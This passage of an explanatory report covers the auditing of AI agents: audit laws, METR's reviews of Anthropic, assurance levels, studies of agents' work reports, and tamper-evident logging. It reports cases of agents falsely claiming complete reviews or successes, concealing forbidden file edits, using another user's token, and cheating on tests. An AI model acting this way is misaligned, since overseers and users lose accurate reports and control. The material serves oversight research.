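The city was in a better position to find out, because it can ask employers for information. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible department relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors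 found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

Two complaints would be weak evidence of good conduct even with a perfect helpline, because rejected applicants seldom know that software made the decision and can't see the impact ratio without a published report. The difference between one case and 17 is more informative because both teams examined the same companies. It suggests that a reviewer's expertise and effort can matter as much as the legal right to inspect, though the 17 were only "potential" cases and some may have innocent explanations.

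### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, rather than to the employers or shops that use them. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

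There is no evidence yet on how well these audits will work. New York City's experience suggests that an auditor who mainly compares a developer's published safety framework with its internal procedures could find that all the required documents exist without testing whether staff followed them. To check a commitment such as "we monitor our internal agents", an auditor would want the monitoring alerts for a given month, the matching agent logs, and a record of what staff did about each alert. The law covers only a few, well-known developers, so the state shouldn't have New York City's difficulty working out who needs an audit.

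### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some AI companies voluntarily admit outside reviewers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Its reviews of Anthropic are the most informative public example because they show how the evidence a company shares affects what a reviewer can conclude.

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other unpublished evidence. The reviewers considered this progress but acknowledged that their methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report for Claude Opus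 4.6 in March, it again saw the unredacted text and also assessed the redactions. This assessment is useful because readers of the public version can't judge for themselves whether the redacted text would change their minds.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the report's survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models weak evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how badly people estimate such things. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automated it.

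METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had shown the reviewers some of this evidence during other projects. The reviewers did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. So even this critical review, by people with unusual access, did not cover all the evidence.

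Survey evidence is easy to publish and hard to check. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, ran into the same problem with a later survey in which Anthropic's staff reported large productivity gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company for very basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent on their answers. Anthropic could have provided both without revealing anything about how it builds models.

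In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

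Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible, since details of how a company doubled its rate of progress would interest competitors. But without the data behind the estimate, an outside statistician can't test whether another way of measuring progress would give 1.3 or 3 instead of 2.

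Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The threshold applies either way, so the practical result may be the same. But an assessor's evidence might settle whether a company has already seen a dangerous speed-up or only expects one, and here readers have to rely on two organisations' summaries.

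All of this concerns the company's models, staff and research, and none of it audits what an agent did in a particular case. METR has done something closer to that, a brief investigation of agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. It has also tested how well the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI catch misbehaving agents. Such a test can be more useful to an auditor of agents than a general risk report, because it helps the auditor judge how much weight to give a month without alerts.

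Independence is harder to ensure here than in New York, where the auditor may not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. METR depends on companies for access, and they have also given it tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models. METR has still criticized Anthropic's reports, which is decent evidence that this dependence hasn't silenced it. But a company that disliked the criticism could legally decline the next review.

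### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale for audits, because readers could easily take "independently reviewed" to mean the same thing in each of these cases. It defines a frontier audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

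The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. An audit at level 1 examines particular systems for a limited time, and the auditor still takes much of what the company provides on trust. Higher levels require broader access and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers now and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They don't think anyone can yet carry out audits at the top levels.

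Financial auditors and assessors of security software have long used graded levels of assurance, and the idea suits AI well. To check the claim that "no internal agent disabled its monitoring in March", an auditor at a low level might interview the security team and read the alerts the team selected. An auditor at a higher level would choose which days to examine, pull the logs directly and compare them with the cloud provider's records. If neither audit found a violation, the second would be much stronger evidence for the claim.

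The METR assessments have features of more than one level. The reviewers saw sensitive internal material, which is more than many auditors get, but they worked for a limited time on evidence that came from Anthropic. A single level wouldn't show this mixture, so it would help if each report also listed what the auditor asked for and didn't receive. The proposal is still mostly a design. Nobody has shown that two audit teams would assign the same level to the same engagement, or that audits at level 2 find more problems than those at level 1.

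### Companies that read their own agents' transcripts

AI companies have the best access to their own logs, and some now read large numbers of transcripts. A transcript is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, tool calls and results, and usually its reasoning. Companies report some of what they find in system cards, the documents they publish with new models.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes cases in which the model went too far to finish a task during trial use by staff. In one, it lacked the credentials for a job on the code-hosting site GitHub. It found and used an access token that it had identified as another user's.

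The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. One version found a way to edit files without permission and kept its changes out of the project's change history. An auditor with only that history would have seen nothing unusual. Anthropic could find the edits because it also had a transcript of the model's tool calls.

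A rate below 0.001% could still mean nearly 100 cases in 10 million interactions. It also covers only detected cases, and the number missed depends on how well the reviewers, which are largely language models at this scale, recognise concealment. Few outsiders can check this, because a system card contains only a handful of examples chosen by the company. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing cases that embarrass it, but a reader can't tell from the card which cases it left out.

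Outside reviewers have used the same method when companies have let them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer read the reasoning that GPT-5 produced during tests before its release. The review helped establish that the model probably wasn't deliberately underperforming, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about whether the test results could be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, although they were the company's own statements. Using both methods seems sensible because the checklist can cover matters that never appear in a transcript, such as how OpenAI trained the model.

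### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents disclose about them, using public information and correspondence with the companies. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Thirteen of the agents operated with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those.

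The last figure matters because a developer may have tested a model thoroughly but never tested the agent built on it. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent email in a chat may behave differently when it has a mailbox, a customer database and a long list of tasks. Official guidance has the same gap. Zhao points out that a NIST draft on documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. An approval step is part of the system, so a company could follow the draft in full without describing that step.

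The index measures disclosure, so a developer that published nothing may still have done careful tests. But neither an auditor nor a buyer choosing between two agents can give credit for tests that nobody outside the company has seen. Developers often change their products and documents, so some of the 30 entries will be out of date by now.

### Whether documents and tests are enough

There are good reasons to rely on documents and tests for now. They can prevent harm, because an auditor who finds a missing approval step or a dangerous ability before release can stop the deployment, while a log helps only after the agent has acted. They are also cheaper and expose less private information. A month of the office agent's logs contains private details of many clients, none of whom agreed to let an auditor read them. Until the logging standards are finished, auditors also have to learn each company's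 format and argue about what the logs should have included. For an agent that only sorts one person's calendar, the extra expense of auditing logs seems hard to justify.

The confidentiality argument is weaker when only the auditor gets access. Anthropic's reason for redacting the evidence on acceleration applies to publication, and the company had already shown that evidence to METR. A company can let auditors read logs on its premises, remove clients' names or release only the entries that are relevant to a claim. These measures have drawbacks, but they make it hard to argue that confidentiality rules out all inspection.

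In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send queries and read the answers will miss problems. Access to a model's internal workings lets auditors run stronger attacks and look for the causes of a failure. Access to code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results, which the paper calls outside-the-box access, helps them aim their tests at likely weaknesses. The argument is persuasive for dangerous abilities that a model shows only under unusual prompts. Frontier models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour during an audit is less reassuring than it used to be.

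Full access to the model would not settle the client's complaint about the email, because the model's parameters don't record which files the office agent attached last Tuesday. Casper and colleagues were writing mainly about models. For deployed agents, access to ordinary logs is often more important, and logs are technically much easier to share than a model's parameters.

Documents and tests seem adequate for deciding whether to buy an agent, and they may be enough for many low-stakes uses. They can't support a claim such as "a person approved every external email in March". When a company makes a claim like that to customers or regulators, as companies do, its auditor should have access to the logs and choose which entries to examine. If the company picks 200 emails and the auditor finds no breach, there could still be breaches among the emails it didn't pick.

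## How agents' own reports compare with their logs

An agent also selects what to show when it reports on its own work. Suppose the office agent tells the worker, "I checked all four customer files and sent the summary, which shows a balance of $4,200." A sound log could reveal that the agent left something out, such as a second attachment. It could also show that the agent claimed work it didn't do, such as checking all four files when it opened only three. Or it could show that the agent gave a false value or source, such as a balance taken from another client's file.

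None of these faults requires an intent to deceive. Smyth and colleagues, who measured false claims of completed work, suspect that training is partly responsible. If a grader sees only the final message, a convincing claim to have finished the work can earn as much reward as finishing it. They didn't test this explanation, and it may not cover every case, such as one OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which one of its agents falsely denied something it had done.

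### What the closing message leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in their 5,851 developer sessions, which contain 355,942 tool calls. They split each closing message into separate claims, matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and calculated

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim matched ÷ all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a report, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the logged actions. They therefore mentioned about one action in eleven, the figure given earlier. In the median session, the report mentioned about 5% of the actions.

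A summary is meant to be short, so it will leave out some actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Because each claim can match only one action, the report can cover at most 4/59 of the log, or 6.8%. "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as one action mentioned and eleven omitted, even though it describes all twelve correctly. The researchers call their measure conservative because the model that helped with the matching was too ready to find a match. This does lower the measured omission rate, but the limit of one action per claim raises it.

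Their other measure has much the same problem. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored each list against the log with F1, which averaged 0.20. But a list of four correct actions from a log of 59 would score only 0.13, so a short report scores poorly even if everything in it is right.

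The objection is therefore largely correct about the one-in-eleven figure, which is weak evidence that reports mislead people. Which actions are missing matters more. A good summary of the office agent's run could skip the file reads but should mention the second attachment, and the omission measure counts both equally. Of the 355,942 tool calls, 1,148 matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a whole folder. An auditor would learn more from the share of those commands that the reports mention.

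Omissions in an agent's report are also a weak predictor of whether the developer will later change or remove its code. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer did so.

### Reports that follow the abandoned plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report resembles what the agent did or what it had said it would do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types and calculated

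repair = (share of the report's steps found in order in the plan) − (share found in order in the log)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops without running the tests, then reports that it did all three steps. All three reported steps are in the plan but only two are in the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

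On a scale from −1 to 1, the median repair score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans, increasing by about 0.77 from no departure to complete departure.

Part of this rise follows from how repair is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any steps the report shares with the plan also appear in the log, so repair can't be above zero. Repair doesn't have to be positive when the agent abandons its plan, but in those sessions the reports did tend to resemble the plan more than the log. The measure is coarse because each report has only four claims. Still, an auditor who sees the log depart from the plan has good reason not to rely on the closing message for that run.

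### A checker that believed the agent

The researchers had hoped to measure false claims as well. Simple rules could check a claim that named a file or command, but about half of the claims had to be judged by a language model. To test the model, the researchers coded 99 of the claims it had judged by hand, without seeing its results. They rejected 63 because no action in the log supported them, but the model had accepted 37 of those. Of the 36 claims the researchers accepted, the model had rejected only seven.

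Agreement between the model and the hand coding was very poor (a Cohen's kappa of 0.185), so the researchers drew no conclusion about how often reports contain false claims. The 63 rejections out of 99 don't give a usable rate either, because the researchers sampled only claims that the rules couldn't settle and drew them from each of the model's verdict categories.

In one rejected claim, an agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. In another, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a status check. An auditor who relied on this model alone would have accepted more than half of the unsupported claims in the sample.

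### Claims to have reviewed every file

Smyth and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark, OverclaimBench, by choosing a claim that a program can check. Each of its five tasks asks an agent to review a folder of files: a software team's backlog, a set of mathematical proofs, the code of a billing service, a cloud configuration, or a payments service awaiting release. Each folder is small enough for every tested model to take in at once, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

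Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as "touched" if the agent's tools returned at least one line from it that appears in no other file in the folder. A search that returned such a line counted, as did a read by a sub-agent, but seeing only the file's name did not. This standard is lenient toward the agents. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the distinct lines.

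Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A language model compared each report with the list of untouched files and classified 80.4% of the reports on these incomplete runs as misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%). Agents admitted the gap in the other 19.6%. Overall, about 55% of runs ended with a misleading report.

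Brevity doesn't excuse this, since "I read 30 of the 42 files" is as short as "I reviewed all the files".

The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs but failed to mention the gap in another 66%. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or made a false claim. A buyer who counted only false claims would think Grok was much more honest than Opus 5, although Grok's reports were misleading more often.

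When they left files unread, more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more honest than less capable ones. In a separate test of six models, requiring agents to use sub-agents increased the number of complete reviews, but 83% to 100% of reports on the remaining incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, which shows what the unread files cost the user.

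| The run and its report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Incomplete, full review claimed | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed the most defects, partly because these admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to spot. The pooled figures mix easy and hard tasks, so the differences between rows are only a rough guide to the effect of leaving files unread. The agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the evidence. When they had read it, they reported a defect 83% of the time. A false claim to have read everything does harm later, because it removes the user's reason to look again.

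### Whether file reviews are typical

Smyth and colleagues chose large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The 80.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents mislead people in ordinary work, as the researchers warn.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs of tau2-bench, where a program grades each run by the final state of the database. Agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (36%), the agent's closing message reported a success that hadn't happened, such as a refund that wasn't in the database. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

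Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failures on the airline tasks and 47% on the retail tasks, but only 3% on the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may explain the lower rate, but one set of tasks isn't enough to establish that. On personal-app tasks such as payments and shopping, agents claimed success in 76% of the failures where they gave an explicit status. Those runs used much older models, including GPT-4o.

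*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports, one from each of a random sample of sessions, with the logs that preceded them. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log could support, and 57 had three or more such claims.

The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated the success of the work, which was often partly genuine. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Another reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that showed only that the check had run on 236 files. Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user.

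In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. They kept 16,118 episodes, of which 22.58%, or roughly 3,600, involved inaccurate self-reporting. A developer who believed a false report had no reason to object to it, so this method misses those reports.

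Tang and colleagues found that the share of these episodes involving inaccurate reports grew between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports didn't necessarily become more common. The growth wasn't statistically significant when the researchers analyzed code-editor and command-line agents separately. Inaccurate reports made up a larger share of episodes on the command line, so the growing use of command-line agents may explain part of the trend.

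The percentages from these four studies have different denominators. The last column is closer to the risk that a user faces.

| Study | What its main percentage measures | Main percentage | Share of all runs or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80% | 55% |
| Advani, customer service | Failed runs with a claim of success | 36% | 6% |
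| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with an unfaithful claim | 37% | 37% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developer complaints that involved an inaccurate report | 23% | Unknown |

The rate depends heavily on the task, so the objection about file reviews is correct on this point. A customer-service agent would falsely report success in about one run in sixteen, which is far below the rate on OverclaimBench but still serious for a shop with thousands of customers.

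The coding figures are not fully independent, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Yang and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all used sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that developers had agreed to share. Yang and colleagues also drew their 339 claims from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. Yang and colleagues say their 37% describes the reports they sampled and is not an estimate for the whole collection.

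### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A report can describe every action correctly and still give a wrong number. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers had passed the benchmark's integrity check, which might suggest that agents were inventing data.

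The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the agents' submissions by hand, comparing each with the files that agent produced. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. The files supported 158 of these results but not the other 53. The researchers couldn't find six of the 53 in the files. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

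In one paper, the agent reported that a method increased the resources needed for a quantum computation by a factor of 1.57. The only 1.57 in its files was the time, in seconds, that a step had taken. Other agents reported the result of a single run as an average over three runs, or attributed a figure from the baseline method to their own method.

Searching the log for each reported number missed between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. For the office agent, a search for $4,200 would succeed if any client had that balance, so the auditor has to check that the figure came from the right client's file.

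An agent may have worked out any of the six missing numbers while writing and never saved it, or quoted it from earlier research, so the numbers are not necessarily made up.

### Linking a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for the right source as well as the right value. It first finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around each entry:

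score = shared words ÷ (√(distinct words in both) × √(words around the claim))

In one case, an agent reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and its files contained 0.87487 under a label with the same words. The checking program searches the files for the reported number, then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751. It certifies the claim only if the reported number scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than all ten alternatives, which guards against chance matches in files full of similar values.

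The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and human readers agreed that 78 of those (92%) were traceable. In a representative sample, it would certify only about 23% of results. Most of the results it didn't certify were also traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not a sign that the claim is false.

A language model that saw the same evidence found far more of the traceable results, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. Among results that the researchers hadn't used to tune the program, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. An auditor could let the program certify what it can, use the model to sort the rest, and have people check the results that matter most.

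### Detectors for whole reports

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check claims of every kind. It uses GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report, compare each with the earlier log, and return a verdict with the evidence. They compared FaithDetector with a baseline that gave the same model the same log and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

Across 2,356 claims from 409 reports, FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the simple request. FaithDetector's flags were also correct more often (91% against 79%). In one case, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code used a "Load more" button. Only FaithDetector caught the mismatch.

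This result is promising, and much better than that of the model Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried. The models and tasks differ, so the improvement may come as much from a stronger model as from a better method. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels and the detector could share the same errors.

Advani tested a detector that learns from past runs the wording typical of false successes. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a language model acting as a judge takes about four seconds. When each method flagged 10% of customer-service runs, the detector reportedly found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms.

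The 72-to-13 comparison exaggerates the detector's advantage. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the detector's test but nearly half of those in the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, a judge that flags only 10% of runs can't find much more than a fifth of them, even if every flag is correct. A fairer comparison uses AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random false success above a random true one. It was 0.83 for the detector and at most 0.64 for the judges, where guessing would score 0.5.

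It also judges by patterns in the text and doesn't check whether the refund exists. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of the verdicts were reversed. It can help a shop decide which runs to examine first, but someone still has to check the database for the refund.

### Asking for a better account

Auditors would have less work if agents reported accurately in the first place. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 artificial logs in which an agent's final query never returned an answer. Each log ended with a user's question that only the missing data could answer. Without further instructions, the model ignored the gap in 73 of its answers. With "Be honest in your response." added to the prompt, it ignored the gap in only nine. In most of the other answers, it mentioned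 the problem but still used the old data.

Rocchia then asked the model to add a structured record to its answer, with a section for anything left unresolved. In 71 of the 100 cases, and in 70 on a second run, the model declared that nothing was unresolved. In the second run, the record never revealed a gap that the prose had left out. Unlike a harness's action record, this one came from the same model that wrote the prose. Rocchia had little reason to want this result, since he had designed the record's format for a tool of his own.

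A direct question worked much better. When Rocchia asked whether any query had failed to return data, the model said yes for all 110 logs he checked. However, he asked this only about logs with missing data, so a model that always said yes would have done equally well.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude models coding tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass meant the model had cheated. After each of 55 such passes, Ghosh asked the model for a final report that included anything the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had disclosed none of their 52 cheats while working, mostly because they wrote no visible text.

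This seems to conflict with OverclaimBench, where the prompt also asked agents to describe their work and most incomplete reviews still ended in a misleading report. A cheat may be easier to report because it is a specific piece of code the model has just written, while reporting unread files requires an agent to compare the whole folder with everything it opened. The studies also used different models, and neither shows which explanation is right. For the office agent, "Which files did you not open?" is probably a better question than "What did you do?", and the worker can check the answer against the log.

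### Training a separate honest account

Developers can also train a model to report on itself separately from its main answer. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, the share of attacks that succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6%. The method also outperformed outside monitors of similar capability in 15 environments unlike those used in training. Agents trained to report misbehaviour that the researchers had requested also reported unrequested misbehaviour.

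Because the report is a tool call, it can go straight into the log and trigger an alert. But the training concerns covert misbehaviour. An agent that skips a file and then writes "all files reviewed" may not treat this as misbehaviour, and so may not report it.

OpenAI has also trained models to write a confession after the main answer, rewarding honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), these confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. The same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produce both the answer and the confession, so training for honest confessions could in theory make the model worse at its task. *Split Personality Training* instead proposes training a small set of extra weights to produce the honest account. These weights are switched off while the model does its main work, so training them can't change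 that work.

A confession gives an auditor a specific lead, such as a file that the agent skipped. The absence of a confession is much weaker evidence, because a model can report no problems when there are some. In Rocchia's test, the model declared that nothing was unresolved, even though each log showed a query with no result. Rocchia recommends either checking such declarations against something observable, which would have been simple in this case, or marking them as the model's own claims.

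## How a log is protected against later changes

Checking an agent's claims against its log works only if nobody has changed the log. The office agent's log is an ordinary file on the company's server, and an employee embarrassed by the second attachment could delete "notes.xlsx" from it. Most log protection lets someone else detect such an edit afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

### Hashes and hash chains

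The hashes in an action record come from a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown input from its hash except by guessing.

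A hash depends on the exact characters, so two programs that store the same entry with its fields in different orders will get different hashes. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, therefore recommends converting each record to one fixed format before hashing it.

Separate hashes for each entry would not help much, because the employee could edit an entry and replace its hash. A hash chain links the entries by including the previous hash in each new one:

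hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, read customer file | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 14:03, emailed summary.pdf and notes.xlsx | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 14:04, told the user the task was finished | 7be2 | c950 |

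If the employee removes "notes.xlsx" from entry 2, the entry's hash changes to, say, 19d7. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7be2, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

But the employee can also put 19d7 into entry 3. The hash of entry 3 then becomes e08f, and the chain is consistent again. A computer can do the same for a longer log. At about 48 microseconds per entry, the speed of one recorder, rewriting 10,000 entries would take roughly half a second.

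The rewrite can be detected only if someone else already has the old hash. If the client received c950 on the day of the email, an auditor can see that a log ending in e08f is not the same log. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a system that approves or blocks agents' tool calls and keeps a chained log of its decisions, and acknowledges that someone who could rewrite the whole database would go undetected unless an outside party held the latest hash.

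A checkpoint is a hash stored elsewhere for this purpose. A single checkpoint protects every earlier entry, because each hash depends on all those before it. It does not protect later entries.

### Digital signatures

The logging software digitally signs the latest hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one. An employee who can edit the log but can't access the private key could rewrite the chain but couldn't sign its new final hash. They might still delete every entry after an earlier signed one, since that earlier signature remains valid.

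Signatures help much less when the company itself is under suspicion, because it has the private key and can sign a rewritten log. A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved the entries, not that they are the original ones. Storing the key in special hardware, or splitting it among several people, makes fraud harder for one employee but leaves the company in control of the key.

Signatures can also become unreliable with age. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found by AI, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack didn't affect any system in use. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in December that unreleased models had found further cryptographic weaknesses. The companies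 did not name the affected algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

If a signature scheme fails, anyone able to exploit the weakness could forge a signature and backdate it by years. A company that must keep logs for a long time can prepare by hashing the old log together with its signatures and lodging the result as a new checkpoint before the scheme fails. The hash functions seem less at risk, since NIST still approves SHA-256 and related functions, as Brömme notes.

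### A Merkle tree of eight entries

To prove with a chain that one entry belongs to a log, a company may have to supply every entry between that entry and the checkpoint. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

Suppose a log has eight entries. The software hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes them in pairs to get h12, h34, h56 and h78. It hashes those in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes these two together to get a single hash called the root. The company submits the root as a checkpoint.

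To prove later that entry 3 was in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678.

| Step | What the auditor hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contents of entry 3 | h3 |
| 2 | h3 and the supplied h4 | h34 |
| 3 | The supplied h12 and h34 | h1234 |
| 4 | h1234 and the supplied h5678 | Root |

If the result matches the checkpoint, entry 3 is unchanged. The auditor learns nothing about the other seven entries except three hashes computed from them. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes.

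*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a version of the tree for logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, a proof from the prototype took up 3 KB, while a hash chain might have required 800 MB.

Their tree also lets a company prove that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose an auditor kept the log's roots from when it had three entries and when it had seven. The company supplies five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor checks that the first two hashes reproduce the old root and that all five reproduce the new one. If both match, nobody has changed the first three entries.

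Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to ask for these proofs. If a company knows that nobody will verify a particular checkpoint, it can alter the entries that checkpoint covers without being caught.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank logs on a four-level scale.

| Level | Protection | Could an employee change the email entry unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No means of checking for changes | Yes |
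| 1: append-only | The storage doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder entries | Only by getting around the storage controls |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry's hash includes the previous one | Yes, by recomputing the later hashes, unless someone holds a checkpoint |
| 3: signed | A private key signs entries or batches of entries | Only with access to the key |

Aegis, their firewall for tool calls, reaches level 3 because it chains and signs its records. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

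The scale is useful for quickly comparing methods, but it ignores who controls them. If the company keeps the signing key and nobody outside has a checkpoint, a level 3 log gives a distrustful client very little evidence that the log is unaltered. A level 2 log would be better evidence if the client had received its final hash every evening. An auditor should therefore ask who holds the key and the checkpoints, as well as what the log's level is.

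### Where to lodge a checkpoint

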